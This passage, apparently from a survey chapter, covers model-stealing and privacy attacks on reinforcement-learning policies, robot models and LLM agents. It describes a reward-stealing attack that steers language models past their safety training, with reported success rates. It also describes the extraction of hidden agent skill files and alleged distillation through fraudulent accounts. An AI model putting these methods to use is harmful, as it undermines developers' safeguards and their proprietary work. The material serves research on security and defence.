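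5. The attacker repeats these steps with the new Gaussian. Once the estimate is good enough, the attacker trains the final surrogate on queries drawn from it.

The discriminator works much like the one in GAIL. If D(s, a) is its estimate of the probability that action a came from the surrogate, its training minimises

L_D = −(1/n) Σᵢ [ln D(sᵢ, âᵢ) + ln(1 − D(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

where aᵢ is the target's action in state sᵢ and âᵢ is the surrogate's. If the two actions are identical, the discriminator can do no better than answer ½. States where it recognises the target's action more easily get a larger weight, wᵢ. For each sensor, the update is then

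μ′ = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

σ′² = Σᵢ wᵢ(sᵢ − μ′)² / Σᵢ wᵢ

Suppose the attacker has queried the room controller at −1, 0, 1 and 2 degrees, and the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The plain average of the four temperatures is 0.5, but the weighted mean is 1.3 and the weighted variance is 1.01. The next round of queries therefore centres on 1.3 degrees, slightly closer to the temperatures at which the controller works.

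In this example, the controller's answers near 0 degrees differ by about a thousandth, which gives the discriminator very little information. Hopper is easier because its torso starts at a height of 1.25 and its other ten readings start near 0, according to Gym's documentation. A raw air-pressure reading of about 100,000 pascals would lie far outside a standard Gaussian, and the target's answers might show no difference to guide the search. An attacker who could guess the units would have a much better starting point.

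### Harder to copy where it operates

The search depends on the claim that a policy is harder to imitate in the states where it operates. The room controller shows why this might be true, since its action depends closely on the temperature near 20 degrees but barely changes far from 20. The outputs of many trained policies level off in a similar way, so unrealistic inputs often produce an extreme action that a surrogate can easily learn.

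To test the claim, Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz compared the surrogate's error on queries held back from its training with the distance between the query distribution and the true distribution of states. The rank correlations ranged from −0.78 to −0.84, where −1 would mean that moving closer to the true distribution always increased the error. These correlations are strong, but they cover only the policies tested.

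The surrogate's error on held-back data gives the attacker a way to compare query distributions without seeing the environment. Lower error is better when training an ordinary model, but here a higher error suggests that the queries have moved closer to the states that matter. The attacker must train each surrogate with the same effort for this comparison to work, because poor training also raises the error.

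An attacker who finds a high error on realistic states still has to reduce it with more queries and training, and cannot run the finished surrogate in the environment to see whether it works. The researchers could measure the return ratio only because they had the simulator.

### What the attack copied

On Hopper, the surrogate reached a return ratio of 97% after 5 million queries. Copying worked less well on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz also adapted earlier attacks that need no real data, including DFME ("data-free model extraction"), which was developed for image classifiers. Stealthy Imitation consistently outperformed these adapted attacks.

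The Hopper result is better evidence of stolen knowledge than the high rewards in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the attacker could train good policies without copying. In Stealthy Imitation, the attacker has no access to the environment or its rewards, so the surrogate's skill must come from the target's outputs.

Zhuang presents a further set of tests as stealing policies from a real-world robot, although the tests used a simulated Panda robot arm. The surrogate achieved about 100% of the target's result for reaching a point, 70% for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and 21% for sliding an object to a target. Sliding probably leaves the least room for error, because the arm has to push the object towards a place the arm can't reach, so it can't correct a bad push. When reaching for a point, the arm can keep adjusting until it arrives.

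The shape of the estimated distribution may also limit the attack. A Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each sensor ignores how the readings vary together. A robot that leans forward usually bends its joints to match, but the attacker samples the lean and the bend independently, which produces many postures that never occur. Picking up an object also has distinct phases, with the gripper open and then closed, and a single bell curve for the gripper would put many queries between the two.

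### Random answers outside the normal range

Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz propose a countermeasure in which the target policy answers normally when a query lies within the range of states it encounters in use, and at random otherwise. Zhuang reports that this disrupts the attacker's estimate of the state distribution and lowers the attack's return ratio to nearly zero.

Suppose the room controller returned a random number between −1 and 1 for every temperature outside its normal range. No surrogate could predict those numbers. Even the best guess, which is always 0, would have an average squared error of 1/3. The unrealistic states would then be the hardest to imitate, so the search would favour them over realistic ones.

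*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a precursor of this idea for classifiers, a defence that gives wrong predictions for inputs unlike the training data. It lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and that of the protected model by less than 0.5%. Wrong answers can do much more harm when they come from a controller. If a fault or a collision puts a machine in an unusual state, a random motor command could make the accident worse. The owner would need to apply the defence only to outside queries, or have a separate safety controller take over in unusual states.

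An attacker who knew about the defence might use its purely random answers to find the range of states it is meant to hide. If the target normally gives the same answer to the same state, sending each query twice would reveal which answers are random. Under the earlier assumption that one query in 13,000 is realistic, finding a first valid state would take about 26,000 queries. The attacker could then change one reading at a time to find where the random answers begin. Halving the search interval 20 times for each of the 22 limits, with two queries per test, would add only 880 queries. This calculation assumes that the owner sets the limits separately for each sensor.

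The owner could instead give the same false answer whenever a query is repeated. *ADAGE* (2025) proposes this remedy for noise added to a GNN's outputs. The attacker might respond by comparing the answers for nearby states, since a good controller rarely switches from full heating to full cooling over a hundredth of a degree. False answers that changed smoothly from state to state would be harder to recognise.

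*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) shows more generally that an attacker can easily reconstruct a model when its owner adds independent noise to the answers, and that effective perturbations need to depend on the queries. For a linear model with such noise, the number of queries the attacker needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the squared error the attacker will accept. Outside the range, the policy defence instead hides the answer completely, so averaging answers recovers nothing useful. Inside the range it leaves the answers exact, so an attacker who already knows realistic sensor values, perhaps from an equipment manual, could clone the policy there without triggering the defence.

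### Whether millions of queries are realistic

Hopper's actions are 0.008 seconds apart, according to Gym's documentation. At that rate, 5 million queries, the equivalent of 5,000 full episodes, take about 11 hours. A remote service that evaluates a small policy network could answer faster. A building's cooling controller that accepted one set of readings every five minutes would take almost 48 years to answer the same number of queries.

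The number of queries is also large compared with the number of steps needed to train a policy. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn to hop in this simulator in roughly one to three million steps. An attacker who recognised the machine and could build a reasonable simulator might therefore do better to train a new policy. Stealthy Imitation makes most sense when the attacker can't reproduce the environment but has nearly unlimited access to the controller. Few respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues said they allowed such access.

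The first rounds would also be easy to notice, because with standard Gaussian queries, half of the states sent to Hopper's policy would put the robot's torso below the floor. An owner who logged the inputs could block such a client long before it reached 5 million queries, though a client who knew realistic ranges for the states from the start would stand out less.

Zhuang acknowledged in late 2025 that the number of queries needed for reliable copying "remains high". The dissertation suggests choosing each query based on earlier answers, especially for systems whose owners limit or monitor access. Zhuang's later extraction attacks targeted medical report generators and image classifiers, leaving the problem of copying a controller with far fewer queries to future research.

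## What does a policy reveal about its rewards and training environment?

An attacker may want to know how a policy was trained, even with no use for a copy of it. A robot's policy can reflect the layout of the building where the robot trained, the reward its owner chose and the recordings it learned from, and the owner may want to keep any of these private.

### Recovering a floor plan

In 2019, Pan and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid of free cells and obstacles. When they removed all the obstacles, the agent still followed its old path because it had memorised the map instead of learning to navigate.

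For the attack itself, they generated 20 floor plans of 7 × 7 cells and trained agents that sensed only distances in eight directions. The attacker could query the agent's action in any state and knew some rules of the floor plans, such as that walls were one cell thick and that the free cells formed one connected space. The attack used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of guesses by keeping and recombining the best ones:

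1. The attacker generates random floor plans that obey the rules.
2. For each plan, the attacker trains a policy and counts the states in which it acts like the target.
3. The plans with the highest counts stay in the set.
4. The attacker fills the other places by joining parts of two good plans and flipping a few cells at random.
5. After many rounds, the attacker picks the plan with the highest count.

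The table gives the percentage of cells that each search method classified correctly as free or blocked. The DQN agents revealed only their chosen action, while the policy-gradient agents revealed the probability of every action.

| Search method | DQN | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses, keeping the best match | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.6% | 71.4% |
| Genetic algorithm | 89.6% | 95.8% |

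At 95.8%, the attacker gets about 47 of the 49 cells right. A plan with no walls would also score well if most cells were free, so the lead over random guesses is more informative than the percentage. The probabilities probably helped because different floor plans can lead to the same best actions. A real building would be much harder to reconstruct than a 7 × 7 grid, since the attacker has to train a new policy for every guess.

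### Picking the training environment from a list

In Pan and colleagues' other attack, the attacker trains several practice policies in each candidate environment, runs every policy in all the candidates, and records the mean and variance of its rewards in each. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict a policy's training environment from these statistics. Finally, the attacker runs the target policy in all the candidates and uses the classifier to infer which one it was trained in.

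| Task | What differed between candidates | Candidates | Random guessing | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Torso density, joint friction or motor power | 6 | 16.7% | 81.3% |
| HalfCheetah | The same | 6 | 16.7% | 82.3% |
| Two-legged walker | Speed setting of the robot's body | 9 | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Car-racing simulator | Friction of the road, pavement and fences | 5 | 20.0% | 94.3% |

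The attacker can't simply choose the environment where the target earns the most. A racing policy trained on a normal road did just as well on rough and very rough ones, but the classifier could also use its results on the slippery roads. This casts some doubt on the researchers' suggestion that policies that work in many environments leak less. They did not test policies trained in many environments at once, which might be harder to identify.

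The accuracies assume that the true environment is on the list. If it isn't, the classifier will still name one of the candidates.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell gave three algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), two for an observer who knows the whole policy and one for an observer who sees only recorded trajectories.

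They had in mind uses such as learning a skill from an expert, but the observer can also be an adversary. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of rangers patrolling a wildlife reserve. The reward for a patrol depends on where the animals are, so poachers who watch the patrols could work out where to hunt.

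Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For instance, if every action earns 0, every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell's algorithms choose a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the all-zero reward, but the chosen reward may still differ from the one the owner used.

Some of the ambiguity follows from a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

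R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The optimal policies stay the same in every environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. Later terms cancel in the same way. In an endless run with bounded potentials, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the policies' ranking doesn't change.

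### An example with three rooms

A patrol robot moves between a dock, a corridor and a store room, which lie in a row. It can wait in the dock or enter the corridor, go either way from the corridor, and stay in the store room or leave it. The owner gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the store room, and γ is 0.5. The table compares this reward with two altered versions, one that gives the store room a potential of 2 and one that gives the dock a potential of −4. All other potentials are 0.

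| | Owner's reward | Store room has potential 2 | Dock has potential −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the dock | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dock to corridor | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Corridor to dock | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Corridor to store room | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Stay in the store room | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Store room to corridor | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| *Total from the dock: go to the store room and stay* | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *Total from the dock: wait there forever* | 0 | 0 | 4 |

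In the last column, going to the store room beats waiting in the dock by exactly 1, as it does under the other two rewards, even though waiting in the dock earns 2 per step and staying in the store room earns only 1. An attacker who took the per-step rewards literally might wrongly conclude that the owner's valuables were in the dock. Shuttling between the dock and the corridor earns a total of 4, the same as waiting. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that single steps can earn a bonus, but no policy can raise its total by repeating a loop.

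This ambiguity gives the owner limited privacy. The attacker can't tell how much each step is worth, but anyone who watches the robot can see that it goes to the store room and stays there.

### How much ambiguity remains

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which rewards fit a given policy. Observing only optimal actions leaves even more possible rewards than the potentials alone account for. For example, the owner could raise the reward for the store room from 1 to 100, and the robot would act the same way.

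A policy that chooses actions at random can reveal more if it follows a known rule that makes better actions more likely. The probabilities then show how much better one action is than another. In the example, the attacker has six rewards to find, one for each of two actions in three rooms. The policy gives one independent probability per room, so three numbers remain unknown, corresponding to the three potentials. If an action can have several outcomes, the attacker also can't tell how its average reward is divided among them.

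*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that an observer can remove most of this ambiguity by watching two such policies trained on the same reward. If the policies have different discount factors, or come from sufficiently different environments, together they can determine the reward up to an added constant. So if an owner uses the same reward to train a separate policy for each of several buildings, someone who sees the policies and knows the buildings may learn more about that reward than any one policy reveals.

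### Why private training may not hide the reward

Differential privacy limits how much the result of a randomised procedure can depend on one part of its input. Let M be a training procedure, and let d and d′ be neighbours, meaning two inputs that differ only in the part to be protected. For every set S of possible results, the guarantee is

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection. The term δ is a small allowance for failure.

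The definition of neighbours determines what the guarantee protects. Neighbours are usually datasets that differ in one record. Suppose a policy learns from 1,000 recorded patrols that all end in the store room. If the owner removes any one of them, the robot still learns to go there from the other 999. The training can therefore hide whether a particular patrol was in the data, but anyone who watches the robot follow the finished policy can still find the store room.

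Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether differentially private training protects rewards. They trained policies on 24 small grids with holes, goals and high-reward cells, using eight methods and nine settings of the privacy budget, one of which added no noise. An attacker who knew the grid's rules and the trained policy then reconstructed the reward by inverse reinforcement learning. The distance between the true and reconstructed rewards did not clearly depend on the budget. Rewards were hardest to reconstruct from policies trained with DQN and easiest from those trained with value iteration, which computes the value of each state directly.

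Prakash and colleagues defined two reward functions as neighbours if they are at most 1 apart in Euclidean distance. But six of their eight methods cap the influence of each training example and add noise. Changing the reward of one cell can affect every example that involves that cell, so capping each example's influence doesn't limit the total effect.

The protection also depends on the numerical scale of the reward. A reward function that gives 1 for the store room and one that gives 1 for the dock are 1.41 apart, which is two neighbouring steps. With ε = 0.1 and δ ignored, the guarantee therefore limits the ratio of probabilities to e^0.2, or 1.22. If both rewards are 100, the optimal policies stay the same, but the distance becomes 141 and the limit rises to about 1.5 million. An owner could satisfy the same formal guarantee with almost no protection for the choice between the two rooms.

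The constant error doesn't by itself show that the attack succeeded. At the tightest privacy budget, the noise in DQN training had a standard deviation of about 94,000, while each example's influence was capped at 1. A policy trained with that much noise should reveal almost nothing about the reward. If reconstructions from it were no worse than those from a noise-free policy, the measured distances may mostly reflect the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. The reconstructed maps from value iteration are more direct evidence of leakage, though they varied in quality. One clearly showed a bar of obstacles, while another marked a dead end as rewarding.

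Chirra and colleagues prove a stronger result about a defence that makes a policy as random as possible while keeping its average reward above a set minimum. An observer who knows how often the policy takes each action in each state can still recover a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. The randomness weakens the robot's preferences but doesn't change their order, so a long enough record of its behaviour reveals them.

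They propose misleading the observer instead. The policy sometimes takes poor routes to make them look valuable, again subject to a minimum average reward. In their experiments, this hid the reward better than randomness or differential privacy did. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) had already found that people identified the true reward less reliably when a policy tried to conceal it. That test doesn't show that concealment would work against inverse reinforcement learning, because a person watching a few runs is a weaker opponent than an algorithm with the full action probabilities.

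### Was this trajectory in the training data?

Membership inference is the task of determining whether a particular record was in a model's training data. For a policy, the record can be a whole trajectory, such as one patient's treatment or a robot's morning in one household.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues (2021) attacked policies trained on fixed collections of trajectories from simulated robots. The attacker trains practice policies on known data and pairs a recorded trajectory with one that a practice policy produces from the same starting state. Using only the actions in these pairs, they train a classifier to tell whether the recording was in that policy's training data, then apply the classifier to the target policy.

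The table gives the percentage of correct answers for single trajectories and for groups of 50, by the maximum length of a trajectory.

| Task | 10 steps: single / group | 100 steps: single / group | 200 steps: single / group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67 / 72 | 82 / 96 | 83 / 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 55 / 65 | 79 / 86 | 81 / 96 |
| Ant (four-legged robot) | 62 / 88 | 71 / 97 | 79 / 98 |

Longer trajectories give the attacker more evidence, but they also produced better policies. Gomrokchi and colleagues attribute part of the extra leakage to the better policies, though the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

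The classifier's accuracy also depends on the order of the steps. It fell significantly when Gomrokchi and colleagues trained the classifier on actions drawn at random from the recordings. A policy's actions affect the states it reaches next, so a policy that has learned from a trajectory may reproduce a whole sequence of movements from it. The policy's training algorithm also shuffles the steps, but the pattern remains because the environment links them again whenever the policy runs.

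Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a simpler way to use the order. They studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. One of their attacks shows the model the images from a recorded trajectory and measures the average change from each action to the next:

(1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖âₜ − âₜ₋₁‖

where âₜ is the model's action at step t and T is the number of steps. Smoother actions count as evidence that the model has seen the recording. For example, the outputs 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 have an average change of 0.10. The same numbers in the order 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 have an average change of 0.15, a difference that an attacker who ignored the order would miss.

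Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each model on half of the demonstrations in four robot datasets and used the other half as non-members. The smoothness attack had an average AUC of 0.999 against OpenVLA but only 0.61 against π₀-fast. Comparing the model's actions with the recorded ones worked against both, with single-step AUCs of 0.92 on OpenVLA and 0.97 on π₀-fast. Averaging over whole trajectories raised the OpenVLA figure to 1.00.

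These models were unusually vulnerable because they trained repeatedly on only about 200 demonstrations per dataset. On one dataset, the AUC of the single-step attack on OpenVLA rose from 0.50 before fine-tuning to 0.80 after 1,000 training steps and 0.91 after 3,000. The most useful defence Peng and colleagues tried was to randomly switch off parts of the network, which lowered the AUC to 0.72 while the robot still completed 67% of its tasks. Adding noise to the actions or rounding them also reduced the leakage but sharply worsened the robot's performance.

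*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) concludes that membership inference attacks are weak threats under realistic conditions. False alarms are a problem here, as they are in link stealing. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the single-step attack on OpenVLA found 70% of the members. If one candidate step in 1,000 had been in the training data, only about 7% of the steps it flagged would be real members. Attacks on whole trajectories did much better, but each test used only 100 non-members, so even a result of no false alarms is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 3%.

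The attacker also needs a copy of the recording they want to test, or at least its images and instruction. Membership inference can confirm that a hospital used a known patient's recording but can't reconstruct a recording the attacker has never seen.

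## Does policy copying extend to language-model agents and large robot models?

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is often a grade for the finished answer. If the model is an agent that can search the web or run programs, an action can also be a tool call, whose result becomes part of the next state. Training another model to reproduce these outputs, which AI developers call distillation, is behavioural cloning with each token as a recorded action.

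Copying a language model is easier than copying a robot's controller in several ways. A query to Hopper's controller returns three motor commands, whereas a 1,000-token answer supplies 1,000 pairs of state and action and may include the reasoning behind the result. The copier can write valid queries without knowing any sensor's scale, and doesn't need a simulator because the next state is just the existing text plus the new token. But if the model is an agent that uses tools, for example to edit files or book flights, the copier has to rebuild the environment it acts in or pay to use it.

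The copier also starts with a capable model. If the surrogate departs from the target's wording, it can usually still finish a sensible answer, so errors compound less than they do for a robot that has begun to fall. But because the surrogate was already capable, it is harder to tell how much it learned from the target. Exact agreement is a poor measure of copying, because even the same model may word its answers differently when given the same question twice.

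### Recovering a reward from answers

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models*, tried to recover the reward behind a model's safety training. They treat a whole answer as one action and start from a standard formula for a model that maximises a reward R while staying close to its earlier version:

π_safe(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

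Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, β sets how strongly training discourages departures from the earlier model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, the safety-trained model refuses it 90% of the time, and refusal and compliance are the only two answers. Refusal has become nine times as likely and compliance one-ninth as likely, so the reward for refusing must exceed the reward for complying by β ln 81, or about 4.4β. Z(x) cancels in this comparison, so the probabilities can be used to find only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt.

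Qian and colleagues worked from sampled answers instead of exact probabilities. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit a small reward model to the answers that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open safety-trained model, gave to harmful requests. This reward model approximates Llama's preference for safe answers. They then used it to steer language models towards answers with a low safety reward.

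They measured success mainly by the share of answers without a standard refusal phrase. A language model also rated the answers' severity from 1 to 5. The table shows results on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target | Answers without a refusal phrase | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 3.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.0% | 2.63 |
| Gemma 7B | 81.5% | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.5% | 2.13 |
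| Qwen 2.5 14B | 60.5% | 1.53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.5% | 1.34 |

The reward model learned from one Llama model also worked against other model families, but the harm was smaller than the first column suggests. Gemma 7B rarely refused, yet its answers had an average severity of only 1.65, probably because many were evasive or useless.

It is less clear that the attack recovered the reward itself. The fitted model gave safe answers high scores and harmful ones low scores, but a classifier that recognises refusals could do the same. Qian and colleagues compared their method with a simpler classifier, which reached 76.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 38.0% on Qwen 2.5 14B. Their method's gain over the classifier was larger on Qwen, which suggests that inverse reinforcement learning learned something more general, though not necessarily the reward that Llama's developer used.

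The attack also needs more than black-box access. An attacker can fit the reward model from answers alone, but steering a target requires some control over how it selects tokens. For GPT-4o, a commercial model, Qian and colleagues relied on the token probabilities the service exposed.

### Copying an agent's hidden skills

Some of an agent's value lies outside the language model, in its skills. A skill is a package of instructions for one kind of work, such as investigating security alerts, and often includes reference data and scripts. A vendor can run the agent on its own servers and sell the results while keeping the skills secret.

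In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents disclose a skill's main instruction file. They scored the leaked text by exact match, overlapping word sequences, similarity of meaning and a leakage ratio judged by a language model. Across three commercial agent architectures and five language models, the file was often easy to extract. Defences at the input, inference and output stages substantially reduced the leakage, but an attacker needs few resources to try again and only has to succeed once.

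This is theft of a document more than imitation of a policy. Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Daydreaming*, came closer to policy copying. Their attacker never asks for the hidden files. It submits ordinary tasks, studies the results and writes a replacement skill that should behave the same way. They scored the replacement on tasks that the attacker had not seen:

share recovered = (U_copy − U_none) / (U_original − U_none)

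U is the agent's performance with the copied skill, no skill or the original skill. If an agent scores 40% without the skill, 80% with the original and 70% with the copy, the attacker has recovered 75% of the skill's benefit. The return ratio would be higher, at 70/80 or 88%, because it includes what the agent could already do without the skill.

The attack recovered between 35.8% and 86.8% of the benefit, depending on which of three language models ran the target agent, so the paper's headline figure of 86.8% is its best case. The evaluation covered only seven skills and five unseen tasks. Still, the copied skills outperformed ones written from the public description alone, so the attacker must have learned something from the target's results.

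The attack needed only about 32 queries per skill, few enough to stay under many query limits that would stop other forms of model extraction. Hiding the agent's intermediate steps would have helped little. In the best case, the attacker recovered 86.8% from final results alone and 87.0% when it could also see the tool calls.

Tsai and colleagues prove that no attacker can be sure of recovering the exact files. Two skills that differ only in text that never affects a result behave identically, so an attacker who considers both equally likely can only guess between them. This protects unused notes in the files but not the working content that customers pay for.

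### The dispute over distillation

The largest alleged cases of policy copying involve commercial language models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had evaded OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

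On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the most significant accusations were against the first three. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also alleged the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

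China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese AI companies.

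Both sides could be partly right, since distillation can be standard practice even if some developers obtained the outputs through fraudulent accounts. The numbers of accounts and exchanges come from Anthropic, an interested party, and outsiders can't check them against its logs. If the figures are correct, a cap on each account achieves little. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and a limit of 99 per account would still have allowed 2.4 million in total.

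For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. These documents are better evidence of the practice than an accusation from a rival government, but we can't tell from them how much any particular model gained from it.

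Sources differ on how important distillation is. The US agencies describe it as central to the companies' strategy, while Just Security makes the weaker claim that engineering alone doesn't explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Reuters adds that wider use of distillation could weaken US limits on selling advanced chips to China. We can't tell from the number of tokens how much distillation contributed, because a developer might use the outputs to teach a model a new ability or only to refine one it already had. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs.

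Future restrictions might provide a rougher test of how much distillation matters. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as methods for detecting and blocking distillation improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies cut off access and Chinese progress barely slowed, distillation would look less important than the advisory alleges.

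### What it costs to copy a robot model

In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) doubt that large robot models are worth copying for thieves. Developers may have trained such a model on vast amounts of private data from many robots and tasks. A thief with access to only one or a few robots, or to a rate-limited online service, might be unable to collect enough of the model's behaviour at a reasonable price, and the copy would probably perform worse than the original. This is plausible, but they give no measurements of the cost.

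Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*, also expect copying to require data and computing power, and the copy to lose some ability. To test whether their watermark would survive copying, they trained students on the actions of two large robot models. For one, π₀.₅, they kept the images from existing demonstrations, replaced the recorded actions with the model's own and trained a student for 1,500 steps. A thief would first have to collect suitable images, so this test doesn't show the full effort of copying either.

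*CAPEX* (Aarya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) isn't a study of theft, but it reports the price of collecting demonstrations from a model. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, controlled a simulated kitchen robot and succeeded in 193 of 360 attempts across 18 tasks. Counting the failures, each successful demonstration cost $1.83 on average and took 37 requests to the model and 6.6 minutes.

They then trained smaller policies on the successful demonstrations and compared them with policies trained on equal numbers of human demonstrations. The table shows average success rates for three kinds of student: ACT, Diffusion Policy, and a version of Diffusion Policy already trained on human data. ACT and Diffusion Policy are standard imitation-learning methods.

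| Student | 20,000 training steps, six tasks: GPT-6 Astra / human | 100,000 training steps, five tasks: GPT-6 Astra / human |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% / 36% | 50% / 50% |
| Diffusion Policy, from scratch | 29% / 35% | 45% / 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, already trained | 55% / 61% | 56% / 71% |

With longer training, the students that started from scratch did almost as well learning from the model's demonstrations as from human ones. Most of the remaining gap for the third student came from one task, moving an object from a toaster to a counter. On a physical arm, the students succeeded in 12 of 60 trials after learning from the model and 9 of 60 after learning from people. Both success rates are low, and the difference is too small to show that either source is better.

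The teacher's ability mattered a great deal. When Aarya and colleagues used the same method with a much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the teacher, the model succeeded in only 5 of 350 attempts. A copier therefore couldn't get such demonstrations from just any available model.

At the average rates, 50 demonstrations of one task would cost about $92 and take five and a half hours, so cost is a weak deterrent to a thief who wants a few specific skills. If copying a general robot model took 50 demonstrations of each of 1,000 tasks, it would cost about $92,000. A competitor could easily afford that, but a single robot would have to run day and night for more than seven months. The copier would also need 1.85 million requests, which a rate limit could slow considerably. Using several robots would shorten the work, although in the physical tests people still had to reset the scene and judge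 whether each attempt had succeeded.

These estimates assume that a private robot model would cost about as much to use as GPT-6 Astra and succeed about as often. They also assume each task needs its own demonstrations, although a student model trained on many related tasks together might need fewer.

If an attacker's robot differs from the target's, the target's motor commands may not fit its joints. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) describes a way to train a compact robot policy from a teacher that uses a different action format. The student learns its movements from recorded demonstrations and takes only internal representations from the teacher. An attacker with black-box access can't see those representations, so they would need a matching robot or a way to translate the actions.

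## What protects the links in a graph?

The owner of a graph can protect its links by adding random noise to them before training a GNN. The noise hides individual links but also disrupts the averaging over neighbours that makes a GNN useful. Edge differential privacy quantifies the protection, so the owner can calculate how much noise to add and how much an attacker could still learn.

### Edge differential privacy

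Edge differential privacy applies the earlier definition of differential privacy to links, without the allowance δ. Two graphs A and A′ are neighbours if they differ in exactly one link, and a randomised procedure M must satisfy, for all neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(A) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(A′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a link can raise the probability of any output by at most 11%, but with ε = 5 the probability can rise by a factor of up to 148. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the procedure works.

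Wu, Long and colleagues tested LinkTeller, their influence attack, against two such procedures. EdgeRand treats each pair of nodes separately. With probability s, it ignores the pair's real entry in the adjacency matrix and replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, so an entry flips with probability s/2. A 1 in the noisy matrix then has probability 1 − s/2 if the link is real and s/2 if it is not. The ratio of the two may not exceed e^ε, so the smallest flip probability that meets the definition is

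s/2 = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 5 this is only 0.67%, but Citeseer has about 5.5 million unlinked pairs, so EdgeRand would add about 37,000 false links to the 4,700 real ones that remain. At ε = 8 it would add about 1,900.

LapGraph keeps the number of links roughly constant:

1. It counts the links and adds noise to the count, using 1% of the privacy budget ε.
2. It adds noise to every entry of the adjacency matrix, using the rest of the budget.
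3. It turns the largest entries into links, as many as the noisy count allows, and sets all the others to 0.

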